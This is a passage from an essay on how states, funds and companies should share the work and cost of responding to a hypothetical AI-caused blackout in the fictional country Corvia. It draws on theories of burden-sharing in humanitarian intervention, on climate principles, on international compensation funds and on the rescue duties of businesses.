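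On Hjorthen's theory, all three should contribute, since sharing the work would not harm the victims. Together they could supply 140 units, so dividing the 60 units in proportion to ability gives A and B 60 × 60/140, or about 26 each, and C 60 × 20/140, or about 9. B could do some of A's units just as well as A, so the two are functionally tied for those units. History then breaks the tie and B's share should rise, though Hjorthen does not say by how much. B probably should not supply all 60, because functional ties exist only where states have capacity to spare.

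Now suppose B's team would arrive a day late, and 100 people a day will die until all 60 units are in place. A and C can still start at once, so any plan that relies on B would lead to 100 more deaths.

| Theory | All equally fast | B a day late |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Mainly B, with no exact figures | Probably A, perhaps with C, with no exact figures |
| Pattison | A supplies 60 | A supplies 60 |
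| Hjorthen | A supplies under 26, B over 26 and C about 9 or less | A supplies 45, C supplies 15 and B supplies none |

Miller now has to weigh B's responsibility against 100 lives. Most people would probably choose A. The choice would be harder if the delay killed one person instead of 100, and the theory doesn't specify how many lives would outweigh B's responsibility. Pattison's answer is the same as before, although A's advantage is now much larger.

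Hjorthen's answer changes because A and B are no longer tied, so B's responsibility cannot justify using B. A and C divide the work by ability, in a ratio of 60 to 20. B may still owe compensation or some other remedy. It should, because otherwise B would save more than 26 units of work by being slow, and C, a small state that did nothing wrong, would do at least 6 units more.

If only some of the work is urgent, B should still contribute. Suppose 40 units will stop the deaths and the other 20 will repair damage over the following month. B can do the repairs as well as anyone despite arriving a day late, so its responsibility is a good reason to give it that work.

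### Miller's missing weights

It is easy to write a formula that combines capacity and causation, but hard to justify its weights. For example, we could divide some of the 60 units by capacity and give the rest to B for causing the danger. When all three states are equally fast, the results are:

| Part divided by capacity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23 | 29 | 8 |
| 50% | 13 | 43 | 4 |
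| 10% | 3 | 57 | 1 |

(Because of rounding, the last row adds up to 61.) B's burden nearly doubles from the first row to the last, and Miller's theory gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

Miller's defenders can reply that any fixed weights would give absurd results in some cases. Judges often weigh several factors without a formula, and people don't usually conclude that courts are useless. But a judge can impose a decision on both sides. Brooks objects in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that there is no international mechanism to make sure that remedially responsible states help. Without a judge, A can stress causation, B can stress legitimacy, and each can wait for the other. Miller's theory therefore seems more useful to a tribunal dividing responsibility after an emergency than to ministers who have to act during one.

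Brooks also objects that Miller's theory may not hold states remedially responsible for suffering that they caused and are to blame for. This is a serious problem if remedial responsibility includes every duty to put things right. But when B is slower, a sensible theory has to excuse it from at least the urgent work, though it would be a mistake to excuse it from everything else as well.

### Pattison's near-equals

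Hjorthen gives the example of five states with legitimacy scores of 80, 79, 78, 77 and 76. On Pattison's theory, the first has to do all the work of intervening, and the other four have no duty to intervene. The problem is worse if the scores are rough estimates, because with an error of even two points, it may be mostly luck which state has to do all the work.

Pattison replies that the other states can take on different duties that are just as demanding, such as paying for the intervention, and that the most legitimate state will probably vary from one crisis to the next. He also notes that this state will often be a rich Western one. Hjorthen answers that money doesn't straightforwardly make up for soldiers' deaths, and that even if the most legitimate state does vary, the burdens could take generations to even out.

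The point about soldiers is convincing for war, but others could compensate Arden for most of what it would lose in Corvia. Pattison's first reply is therefore stronger for a computing emergency than for the military interventions he had in mind, except for the few tasks that put lives at risk.

Naming one agent can also be more reliable than dividing the work, which Hjorthen's objection leaves out. If each of three states has an independent 95% chance of doing what it promised, a plan that needs all three has an 86% chance of working, while A alone has a 95% chance. Sharing is safer if A and B each agree to take over the whole job when another state fails, but A could get the same protection by acting alone with B on standby. C adds nothing to the reliability of this plan, so the case for including it is about fairness.

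Hjorthen also gives practical reasons for sharing the burden. States are more willing to intervene when each bears less of it, and research on UN peacekeeping suggests that more diverse missions are more effective. That research may not apply to software, because three teams editing the same program can easily interfere with each other's work. In that case, Hjorthen's own theory would support using fewer teams.

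States could also take turns intervening. Hjorthen thinks this would be better than current practice but rejects it. Interventions are so rare that it would take too long for every state to have a turn, states might not trust others to take theirs, and some would be much less effective than others. The first objection is weaker for the duty to be *ready*. Several AI developers could each keep a team on call for two months of the year, so they would share the cost of readiness every year even if no emergency occurred for a decade. This would work only for developers with similar abilities, since people in danger shouldn't have to depend on a weak team because of when the emergency happened.

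### How much work history does in Hjorthen's theory

Hjorthen argues that two states can be in a functional tie without being equally able. Suppose C is a better intervener than D, but the task assigned to C is simple enough that D would do it just as well. C's extra ability would not help the victims, so D should do the task if it is historically responsible for the danger. This is Hjorthen's reply to the possible objection that history will almost never matter because two states will almost never be exactly equal in ability.

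This is a good reply when there is capacity to spare. In our three-state example, when the response needs 60 units and all three states are equally fast, A and C could do all of it without B, so B's share could be adjusted substantially. If the response needed 120 units, A and C could supply only 80, and B would have to supply at least 40 whatever it had done in the past. If it needed 140 units, every state would have to contribute its full capacity. Past conduct would then not affect how the work was divided, although it could still affect who paid.

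Speed also matters. If the infected computers in Corvia double every six hours, a one-hour delay leaves about 12% more of them to clean. Few teams will be equally able to help under those conditions, so ability should decide almost everything at first. Once the copies have stopped spreading, an hour will matter much less during the weeks of repairs and inspections that follow, so Brill's responsibility should count for more.

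Hjorthen may give history too little weight in setting the highest cost that a state can be required to bear. He considers whether historically responsible states should accept greater costs than others, but thinks this fits poorly with his own view. For him, a state's past weakens its claim to keep its resources, and he gives no special weight to making amends. Many people would disagree. If a driver hits a cyclist, we expect him to give up more to get her to hospital than we expect of a passer-by, even when both have cars. Raising the limit for Brill would also not slow the rescue, because it would only remove an excuse for refusing to help.

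Hjorthen's approach has a similar problem to Miller's when states are tied, since it leaves the balance between cost, historical responsibility and taint to be settled case by case. But a mistake here is less dangerous, because if two states really are tied, choosing the wrong one is unfair to that state but doesn't harm the people in danger. In a fast emergency, it seems best to follow Hjorthen's ordering and name a single leader, as Pattison does. Officials can do this quickly, then adjust the shares as the danger slows.

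### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Governments have also tried to combine grounds for dividing duties. Their best-known attempt is the environmental law principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every state has to protect the environment but states do not all owe the same. Zellentin notes that it appears in Principle 7 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Principle 7 mentions both states' different contributions to the damage and the greater technology and money of developed countries. The UN climate convention of the same year added the words "respective capabilities".

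The principle combines contribution and capability without specifying a weight for each. The same countries often rank high on both, since many states grew rich by burning coal and oil. The two criteria conflict when a country is rich but has emitted little, or has emitted a great deal but is still fairly poor.

States disagreed about the principle from the start. At Rio, the United States accepted that developed countries had a special role as leaders because of their wealth and expertise, but rejected any reading that implied liability. In effect, it accepted capability as a ground for this role, but not that contributing to the damage created a legal obligation. The difference matters because a country that helps as a leader can present its help as generosity rather than as compensation it owes for damage it caused.

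Philosophers disagree too. In *Climatic Justice and Atmospheric Burdens*, Page grants that contribution seems to be a powerful interpretation of the principle, because it connects the burden with the physical causes of climate change. But he thinks it has too many theoretical and practical problems to be the only basis for sharing burdens. Caney similarly argues that some version of ability to pay must play a crucial role.

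The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes objections to both grounds. Dividing duties by ability to pay takes no account of who caused the problem, and it assumes that the wealthy have a positive duty to assist others, which some people deny. Dividing them by contribution could push very poor people below a decent standard of living by making them pay for emissions they couldn't avoid. But if poor countries should not pay for what they emit while escaping poverty, perhaps rich countries should not pay for what they emitted when they were poor. That would be a reasonable discount, though it would not cover what they emitted after becoming rich.

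There is more agreement about the countries least able to act. Zellentin finds that nearly all writers on climate justice give some weight to ability, if only to show that those with very little capacity cannot have extensive duties. The main dispute is about how to divide the burden among countries that could all do more.

Climate treaties have not settled that dispute. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries only. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers every party, but Caney points out that it does not allocate responsibilities and leaves each country to prepare its own contribution. Nearly 200 governments may be unable to agree to more than that, and they can review their pledges over many years. There would be no time for such reviews in an emergency, and voluntary pledges could easily add up to less than the response needs.

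### Differentiated duties for AI

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the project, and the contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and other technology companies.

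The framework would assign obligations to each country according to its level of development, its technological capacity and its "governance foundation", which presumably means its laws and regulators. It cites as precedents the climate principle and trade rules that give developing countries special treatment. The aim is partly to correct an imbalance in which, in the World Internet Conference's view, developing countries often bear heavy compliance costs but have hardly any influence over the decisions. The Conference reports that only seven of the 193 UN member states had taken part in all of seven major AI governance initiatives, while 118 had taken part in none.

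These criteria mostly reflect the capability half of the climate principle. None of the three measures how far a country contributed to the danger. In our example, the framework would place greater demands on A and B than on C. But if A and B were equally developed and well governed, it would treat them the same, even though B caused the emergency. This omission is understandable in a plan for long-term governance, since nobody knows in advance who will cause an accident, but it is more serious in a plan for responding to one.

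The framework's duties for companies partly fill this gap. Technologically leading developers would have to assess and govern the risks of frontier models, while the people those models affect would keep a right to supervise. Companies that build AI systems would have to make safety part of the design, and companies that use them would have to assess the risks of that use. These duties depend on what a company does, so they match responsibility for the danger more closely.

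They could still conflict with the criteria for countries. Suppose Brill is based in a developing country with few AI regulators. Brill would have demanding duties as a developer, but its government would have lighter ones on all three criteria. It may be fair to spare a poor country the cost of rescuing Corvia, but it would be much less reasonable to excuse its government from ordering Brill to hand over its designs, since the order would require few resources and perhaps no other government could give it. A government with lighter duties should have to spend less, but it should still perform inexpensive tasks that only it can perform.

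The World Internet Conference also proposes an emergency mechanism through which countries could quickly suspend dangerous research, restrict flows of money and technology, or halt the deployment of a model. The precedent is the emergency committee that advises the World Health Organization. The proposal suggests that officials raise discussions of the most serious risks to senior government leaders. But the framework does not connect this mechanism with its criteria for differentiated duties. It does not specify who should declare an emergency, order a foreign company to stop, write a fix, or send engineers to a country that has none, or who should take over if the first choice refuses.

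## Paying for a response and carrying it out

Engineers for Corvia and the money to pay them can come from different countries. *Humanitarian Intervention and Burden-Sharing Justice* (Hjorthen, 2019) separates the duty to undertake a military intervention from the duty to pay for it. A few capable states could then do the work while many others share the cost.

### Why states can share a bill more easily than an operation

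Hjorthen proposes dividing an intervention among states by ability. Since most states can contribute something, this would put forces from dozens of them in the field. The objection is that large coalitions fight badly. Their members' equipment may be incompatible, governments forbid their own troops to do certain tasks, and each contingent can leave the hard work to another.

His example is the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which in October 2017 had 15,982 military personnel from 48 states. But he adds in a footnote that ten of those states supplied 88% of the personnel, so the other 38 sent an average of only 48 people each. He doesn't compare the mission with a smaller coalition doing the same job. The Congo figures are therefore weak evidence that involving many states causes failure, although coordination problems are real.

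Limiting the operation to the number of states that can work together well would avoid these problems, but Hjorthen thinks it would be fairer if the rest of the world contributed too. Other states can contribute money, because fifty governments can pay into one account without disrupting each other's operations.

In the long run, he would like a standing UN force of volunteers, paid for by all states. In the meantime, he suggests extending the UN's existing system for funding peacekeeping. As with Delmar's computing team, a fair bill would also cover readiness. Britain spent at least £950 million on air and sea operations in Libya in 2011, but it could only carry them out because it had already paid for ships, aircraft and crews.

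### Would fair sharing lead to more interventions?

Hjorthen also argues that fair sharing would help the victims, because the usual problem with mass atrocities is that nobody intervenes at all:

1. States are unwilling to intervene when the cost to them exceeds a certain level.
2. Fair sharing spreads the cost over more states.
3. Spreading the cost reduces what each contributor pays, which makes it less likely to exceed that level.
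4. Therefore fair sharing makes states more willing to intervene.

Suppose an intervention costs $6 billion and three powerful states would each pay up to $1.5 billion. Splitting the cost three ways would require $2 billion from each, so they don't intervene. If twenty smaller states pay $100 million each, the three owe about $1.33 billion each and the intervention can go ahead.

But the twenty new contributors previously paid nothing, so their costs rise. If each of them will pay only $50 million, the three powerful states still face bills of $1.67 billion, which is too much. The conclusion therefore depends on how much the new contributors are willing to pay. Hjorthen replies that their shares would be modest and that the states with the most influence over the decision would save money.

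Another objection is that any way of dividing the cost would work, even one based on the number of letters in a country's name. Hjorthen answers that governments and voters are more likely to accept a division they consider legitimate. He admits that nobody has tested the argument as a whole, and that a fair but less effective intervention isn't always better than none.

### Four formulas already in use

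Governments already use several formulas to pay for dangerous events. Four of them rest on quite different principles:

| Scheme | Who pays | Basis of the bill | Main principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN peacekeeping | All member states | National income, with a surcharge on permanent Security Council members | Ability to pay and special status |
| International nuclear compensation | States in the convention | Mostly reactor capacity, partly UN assessments | Responsibility for creating risk |
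| International oil pollution funds | Companies that receive oil by sea | Tonnes received | Benefit from a risky trade |
| US nuclear accident pool | Operators of large reactors | Number of reactors | Mutual insurance among those who create the risk |

#### Peacekeeping

The UN divides its regular budget among states mainly according to national income. Its peacekeeping scale starts from those shares and gives poorer states discounts. The least developed countries pay only 10% of their regular rate, and the five permanent members of the Security Council cover the discounts, according to a UN document on assessments. The General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses of United Nations* (2000) justifies this surcharge by citing the permanent members' "special responsibilities for the maintenance of peace and security".

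The table combines rates from the United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024) with the Secretary-General's proposed 2026/27 budget of $5.23 billion, reported in the United Nations' *Resuming Session ‘Under Considerable Strain’ of Ongoing UN Liquidity Crisis* (2026).

| State | Regular rate | Peacekeeping rate, 2026 | Share of $5.23 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
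| United States | 22.000% | 26.137% | $1.37 billion |
| China | 20.004% | 23.766% | $1.24 billion |
| Japan | 6.930% | 6.930% | $362 million |
| India | 1.106% | 0.221% | $11.6 million |
| Pakistan | 0.123% | 0.025% | $1.3 million |
| Bangladesh | 0.010% | 0.001% | $52,000 |

Each permanent member of the UN Security Council pays about 19% more for peacekeeping than its regular UN budget rate, and together the five owe 61.7% of the peacekeeping budget. A state's role in starting a war does not affect its bill.

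The formula is precise, but the UN has trouble collecting the money. Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports that members owed $4.1 billion for peacekeeping and that two states owed about 88% of it. The United States alone owed $2.95 billion at the end of September, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarises research for Congress. A year earlier, the United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions* (2025) put the American peacekeeping debt at $2.36 billion.

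Part of the debt comes from a 1994 law in which Congress capped American payments at 25% of the peacekeeping budget. At the 2026 rate, the gap between the cap and the assessment is about $60 million a year on the proposed budget, only a tenth of the increase in the debt over the previous year. The cap helps explain why the debt built up over decades, but the recent increase is due more to the Trump administration's decision to delay or stop payments.

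This record offers some evidence about Hjorthen's argument. In September 2025, 49 of the smaller debtors together owed only $318 million for peacekeeping, so modest bills seem easier to collect. But sharing the cost among 193 states did not keep the largest contributor willing to pay. Congress also set its cap as a percentage, so making peacekeeping cheaper would not bring the American share below the cap. Governments apparently care about their share of a bill as well as its size, and they may judge for themselves what is fair.

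Another rule made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent funds to its members, including money it had never received. In June 2026, the General Assembly agreed to suspend this practice for a four-year trial. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports the UN controller's estimate that the old rule would have cost peacekeeping $900 million in July 2027. He said the real solution was for members to pay in full.

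#### Nuclear accidents

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)* is closer to a scheme for dividing responsibility. After an accident, the country where it happened first provides compensation under its own law. If that runs out, the states in the convention contribute to a second layer of compensation. Each state pays 300 special drawing rights (SDRs), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, for each megawatt of its reactors' thermal power. The states then add 10% to the total and divide this extra amount among themselves in proportion to their UN assessments.

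If state *i* has capacity *K*ᵢ and UN rate *u*ᵢ, its bill in SDRs is

300*K*ᵢ + 0.1 × (*u*ᵢ / total *u*) × 300 × total *K*.

Suppose the convention had three members. The first has 100,000 units of reactor capacity and a UN rate of 20%, the second has 50,000 units and a rate of 5%, and the third has no reactors and a rate of 5%. Their capacity charges are 30 million, 15 million and zero SDRs. They split the extra 4.5 million in the ratio of their UN rates, 20:5:5, so in total they pay 33 million, 15.75 million and 0.75 million SDRs.

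According to an IAEA factsheet, more than 90% of the fund's money comes from states with nuclear power, based on their nuclear capacity. Half of the fund is reserved for damage that crosses borders, which gives neighbouring states a reason to join. The UK government (2026) describes an amendment that would stop charging states without reactors. This would tie contributions more closely to who creates the risk, though the sums involved are small.

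Reactor capacity is a crude measure of risk, because a country owes as much for a well-run reactor as for a carelessly run one of the same size. But capacity is easy to verify, and officials can calculate the bills without deciding who was at fault. Diplomats adopted the convention in 1997, but it didn't take effect until 2015, partly because it needed at least five states with a combined 400,000 units of capacity (IAEA, *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, 1998). No accident has yet required payments from the fund, so nobody knows how promptly governments would pay.

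The United States has a separate scheme for its reactors under the Price-Anderson Act. Operators carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator of a large reactor must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident occurred. With about 95 reactors, this could raise some $15 billion. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but no accident has cost enough to trigger the charge on all operators.

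An operator owes at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the maximum would take more than six years. That pace may be acceptable for compensation, but it would be much too slow to fund a response unless somebody lent the money first.

#### Oil spills

The international oil pollution funds have been used more often. A shipowner, normally through an insurer, pays for damage from an oil spill up to a limit. The 1992 Fund then covers further losses until the two payments together reach 203 million Special Drawing Rights (SDRs). Companies such as refiners finance the Fund if they receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. They pay a fixed amount per tonne, even if none of their oil was on the ship that spilled.

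The funds have handled more than 150 spills since 1978, and oil receivers have paid nearly all of their bills. The funds' weakness has been the limit on payments. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, losses so far exceeded the available money that the Fund at first paid claimants only 15% of what it judged they had lost. Governments responded by creating an optional third layer, which raises the limit to 750 million SDRs for countries that join.

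The oil funds collect their money more reliably than the UN, probably because they bill companies, which national courts can force to pay. Oil companies also want to keep their access to the ports. The UN has much less power over a large state that refuses to pay.

### A fund for AI emergencies

Suppose three states, X, Y and Z, want to raise $1 billion for AI emergencies, with half divided in proportion to compute and half in proportion to national income. X has 70% of their combined compute, Y has 20% and Z has 10%. Their shares of combined income are 40%, 35% and 25%. X owes 70% of $500 million plus 40% of $500 million, a total of $550 million. Y owes $275 million and Z owes $175 million.

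Changing the weights changes these bills considerably:

| Weight on compute | X pays | Y pays | Z pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400m | $350m | $250m |
| 25% | $475m | $313m | $213m |
| 50% | $550m | $275m | $175m |
| 91%, about the nuclear convention's weight on capacity | $673m | $214m | $114m |
| 100% | $700m | $200m | $100m |

Every ten percentage points of weight moved from income to compute costs X another $30 million and saves Y and Z $15 million each. X will therefore prefer income, while Y and Z will prefer compute. But under every weighting, X owes at least $400 million, Y at least $200 million and Z at least $100 million. They could pay these amounts immediately, giving the fund $700 million, and argue about the remaining $300 million afterwards.

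Compute is harder to count than reactors. Suppose half of the compute in Z belongs to companies from X. If the fund counts chips by their owner's nationality instead of their location, X's share rises to 75% and Z's falls to 5%. With equal weights, X's bill rises to $575 million and Z's falls to $150 million. The fund would also have to decide whether to charge the same for chips used to forecast the weather as for chips used to train frontier models. Compute partly measures ability to help and partly benefit from AI, so it is only a rough guide to who creates the danger.

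Billing companies directly, as the oil funds do, might be better. A company could contribute part of its share as compute, much as some vaccine makers have agreed to set aside doses for emergencies. Charging every frontier developer after an accident, as in the American nuclear model, would be less dependable. There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, and one large accident might ruin the company that caused it and scare investors away from the others.

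The value of the work a country does should also count toward its share of the cost. If Y's share is $275 million and its engineers do $200 million of work, Y should owe only $75 million in cash. If Z's share is $175 million and it does $250 million of work, the fund should pay it $75 million. A country could then send its best people without bearing more than its share.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout proposed that governments cover AI developers' liability for catastrophes and charge them compulsory fees based on the risk they create, as estimated by surveys of experts. The fees could pay for safety research. In the same year, the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to give poorer countries access to compute, data and training. Trout's scheme could help to compensate Corvia, and the UN fund might make it better prepared, but neither proposal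 included a reserve to pay a response team during the blackout.

### Can money replace action?

#### Risk to life

Peacekeeping illustrates Hjorthen's point that money doesn't simply make up for soldiers' deaths. According to Geo News' *Pakistan reaffirms peacekeeping commitment amid deepening UN funding crisis*, 182 Pakistani peacekeepers have died serving the UN. Pakistan's low assessed contribution to the UN is fair given its income, but it doesn't spread the loss of those lives among other countries.

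All UN members must help pay for peacekeeping, but the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* describes the contribution of military and police personnel as voluntary. This respects governments' reluctance to risk their citizens' lives, but it leaves the duty to carry out missions with the members as a whole, so the UN would have no peacekeepers if every member chose only to pay.

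The fund could compensate most of the helpers in Corvia with money, but it would still need an agreement with Arden before an emergency. Without one, those able to write the fix might refuse to sell it, even with $1 billion available, or Arden might demand a huge price once the blackout had begun. A duty to do the work at cost would protect Corvia from both problems, and the fund could add a modest payment for readiness. It should also provide for the families of volunteers who take on the few dangerous jobs.

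Paying instead of acting raises a special problem when the payer is responsible for the harm. Hjorthen and Duus-Otterström (2016), in *Humanitarian intervention and historical responsibility*, criticise Cécile Fabre's suggestion that historically responsible states should fund interventions they ought not to join. They worry that such a state would escape the worst burdens, and that local people might reject an intervention it had paid for as readily as one it carried out. Brill should send its engineers, not just money, if only they understand the designs. If they would slow the urgent work, Brill should pay instead. The worry about local support is easier to address, because money from a common fund is less visibly Brill's.

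#### Control by the payers

Those who provide money often want influence in return. *The United Nations System* (Blanchfield, 2024) identifies withholding funds or attaching conditions to them as Congress's main tool for influencing American policy at the UN. In May 2026, the American representative welcomed a proposed 7.5% cut in peacekeeping spending and called for further structural savings. Taxpayers are entitled to ask whether a mission is wasting their money, but a large funder, like a highly capable helper, may gain too much say over which emergencies get a response.

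In the AI fund with equal weights, X supplies 55% of the money. If X could refuse to pay after each emergency began, it would have nearly a veto. The fund could reduce that power by collecting contributions in advance and having an independent panel release them when an emergency met agreed conditions, though X could still threaten to leave before the next round of payments. The other members could also limit any one state's share. Y and Z would then have to pay more or accept a smaller fund, but that may be worth it to depend less on X.

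#### Paying as a licence

A company that pays into an emergency fund may feel it has bought permission to be careless. The risk is greatest when its fee does not depend on its conduct. Suppose Brill pays $20 million a year whether or not it tests its updates, and would save $10 million by skipping the tests. The fee gives Brill no reason to test. Worse, its directors may expect the fund to pay for any accident.

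The nuclear and oil schemes partly avoid this by making the operator or shipowner responsible for the first layer of losses. In Britain, a nuclear operator's minimum liability is €700 million (UK government, 2025). An AI fund could do the same, and could also charge higher fees to companies that fail inspections and recover money from any that break the rules. Sharing the bill can also lead companies to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at one plant could hurt every operator.

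Higher fees would not deter a company profitable enough to pay them and carry on, so a regulator still needs the power to stop a dangerous test or release, even if the company has paid for the damage in advance. Corvia's hospitals need electricity during the blackout, and money a year later cannot replace it.

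## The duties of companies with rare abilities

If capacity decides who writes the fix for Corvia, the work goes to Arden. Its directors can object, as no government could, that they run a business, had no part in the faulty update, and have investors who never agreed to fund a rescue service. Business ethicists disagree about whether a company in that position has to help just because it can.

### Dunfee's minimum

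By the early 2000s, drugs could keep people with HIV alive for many years, but few infected people in sub-Saharan Africa could get them. In *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes*, Dunfee (2006) argued that the global pharmaceutical companies had a duty to help, because a firm with a "unique competency" to rescue the victims of a human catastrophe must put substantial resources into its best efforts to aid them.

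Dunfee also proposed that the firm spend at least the largest of four amounts: its own social investment in the most recent year, its five-year trend, the average for its industry and the average for its country. If these are $40 million, $35 million, $55 million and $50 million, the firm owes at least $55 million, which is $15 million more than it spent on all its social projects last year.

Using the largest amount as the standard stops a company from choosing the most convenient comparison. A company that has never given much has to match its industry, and a generous one can't cut back to match rivals that give less. Dunfee allows a company in financial trouble to spend less, and allows any company to continue other social projects if the case for them is equally compelling. For example, a company would not have to close a malaria programme that saves as many lives as its AIDS work would.

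If the rule applies again in each year of a long epidemic, it becomes steadily more demanding. In an industry of three companies that spend $20 million, $40 million and $90 million, the average is $50 million, so the first two must raise their spending to that amount. This raises the average to about $63 million, which they must match the following year. Their required spending keeps rising towards the $90 million that the most generous company spends. Patients would benefit, but the other two companies would have good reason to fear having a generous competitor.

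None of the four amounts depends on how many people need help. The minimum would stay the same if the number of patients doubled, and it could be almost nothing if every company in a rich industry gave almost nothing. That may be tolerable, since a minimum only marks what is plainly too little.

The floor fits AI developers poorly. Many are too young for a five-year trend to mean much, and there are so few frontier developers that one company can move the industry average. Fast growth also makes past spending a bad guide. A developer that gave away 1% of its $2 billion revenue last year spent $20 million. If its revenue is now $6 billion, the same $20 million is a third of 1%.

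A developer's contribution is also hard to value. Free use of a model might be worth $55 million at list price but cost only $15 million to supply, and applying Dunfee's rule means choosing one of these figures. In Corvia, the choice would matter little, because Arden could spend $55 million on generators for hospitals while the engineers who could end the blackout carried on with their usual work. Dunfee's demand for best efforts should rule this out, and it seems the more useful half of his principle for AI developers. Under it, when only a few companies can do a task, each would have a duty to do it, up to a ceiling on cost.

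### Companies as rescuers

By "unique", Dunfee presumably means an ability that few others share, since he applies his principle to several drug companies at once. Taking the word literally would lead to an absurd result. Suppose Arden is the only company that can remove the copies, and then Calder learns how to do it too. Neither company's ability would now be unique, so neither would have a duty to remove them, even though the chance of a rescue had improved.

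Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, sets out four conditions that philosophers commonly place on the duty to rescue a stranger. The need must be urgent, and the rescuer must have the ability to help, the opportunity to help, and a way to do it with only modest sacrifice. Some add a fifth condition, that nobody else is better placed to help. Wood replies with a real case in which the customers of a bar watched a rape and did nothing. Even if no customer could have stopped it alone, they could have stopped it together, so each had a duty to try to get the others to act. Likewise, neither Arden nor Calder can excuse itself on the grounds that the other could help, and each must contact the other to agree on who acts first.

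The difference between ability and opportunity matters more for software than it first seems. A trained first-aider has the ability to treat crash victims anywhere, but the opportunity only where she is. Arden's engineers can work on Corvia's computers from another continent, so distance hardly limits them, but they still need Corvia's consent and Brill's designs. Asking for both costs little, so Arden should do it on the first day, even if it is still unsure whether it can afford the rest of the work.

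The hardest part is deciding how much cost counts as "modest". One group of business ethicists whom Wood cites would excuse a firm if helping disrupted its business or significantly reduced its earnings. By that standard, Arden could refuse, because it would have to withdraw its model from paying customers. That seems much too lax when a blackout is killing 300 people a day. As with states, the cost a company is expected to accept should rise with the number of people whom only it would save.

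*Beyond Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility* (Telesetsky, 2015) argues that human rights law may already give some companies a legal duty to help, not just a moral one. On this account, a company working in a disaster zone should act as a first responder if it can supply useful goods or services, until government relief arrives. Unlike charity, this duty might be enforced by a court. After the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984, Union Carbide, whose Indian subsidiary ran the plant, gave $2 million to a relief fund. If that payment was partial performance of a legal duty rather than charity, victims could ask whether it was enough.

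Limiting the duty to companies in the disaster zone makes sense for trucks and bottled water, which are most useful nearby, but it would be a poor rule for an AI emergency. Arden would owe no help because it has no office in Corvia, while a supermarket in the capital would. Telesetsky also bases the duty partly on a company's "sphere of influence", an idea that John Ruggie, who wrote the UN's framework on business and human rights, had already rejected.

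### Ruggie's refusal to start from influence

John Ruggie, a political scientist whom the UN Secretary-General appointed as his special representative on business and human rights, wrote that framework. The idea he rejected came from the Global Compact, which the UN launched for companies in 2000. It pictured a company's influence as a set of circles, with employees in the middle, then suppliers, the market, the local community and finally governments. Influence, and presumably responsibility, shrank towards the outside. In 2003, a group of UN experts drafted rules that would have given companies nearly all the human rights duties of states within their "spheres of activity and influence".

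Ruggie (2008) objected in *Clarifying the Concepts of "Sphere of influence" and "Complicity"* that "influence" had two meanings. One is impact, the harm a company's activities or relationships cause. The other is leverage, its power over others who cause harm or could prevent it. Ruggie thought companies were always responsible for their impact, but responsible for their leverage only in particular circumstances.

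Leverage can be a general basis for responsibility only if "can implies ought". Philosophers usually accept the reverse, that nobody ought to do what they can't do, but it doesn't follow that people must do everything they can. A large bank could probably influence thousands of borrowers, and it would be strange to blame it for whatever each of them did. Ruggie also thought it undesirable to require companies to act wherever they had influence, especially over governments.

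He also argued that such a rule invites manipulation, because a government could neglect a duty in the hope that public pressure would make a company perform it. In his main report that year to the UN Human Rights Council, he added that companies are "specialized economic organs, not democratic public interest institutions", so their responsibilities should not simply copy those of states.

Ruggie's alternative was a responsibility to respect human rights, which means doing no harm. A company has to look for harm it might do, prevent it, and deal with what it failed to prevent. He rejected limiting this responsibility to what a company controls or causes, because those limits could let it ignore suppliers that it did not legally control. He also told the UN Human Rights Council that good deeds elsewhere can't make up for harm. By that standard, Brill could not excuse its faulty update by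 pointing to a school it had built.

These are strong reasons against a duty that arises from influence *alone*, as Ruggie himself put it, but they leave open whether influence combined with something else could create one. According to Wood, Ruggie accepted in a 2010 report that a natural disaster or public health emergency might give any capable body compelling reasons to contribute temporarily. He did not develop the point, although it covers the cases where a company's help would matter most.

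### Wood's conditions for leverage

Wood agrees with Ruggie that ability by itself is not enough. A prosperous Canadian company with no ties to Cambodia does not become responsible for Cambodian children just because it could help them. For Wood, a company has a responsibility to use its leverage when four conditions hold:

1. It has a morally significant connection with the victims or the wrongdoer, or the interests under threat have a close connection with its own business.
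2. It can make an appreciable contribution, alone or with others.
3. It can do so at modest cost.
4. The threat to human rights is substantial.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and the more fully a company meets any one of them, the stronger its duty. A company with close ties to the victims should accept a greater burden than a company with no ties to them. A company owes a reasonable effort to influence others, since it can't guarantee what they will do.

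The conditions are looser than those for rescuing a stranger. The threat need not be immediate or deadly, and the company need not be likely to succeed by itself. Wood can set looser conditions because the first one rules out most of the world's companies. For example, an oil company working in one part of Nigeria need not protest against a death sentence passed by a court in another part, where it has no business, suppliers or customers.

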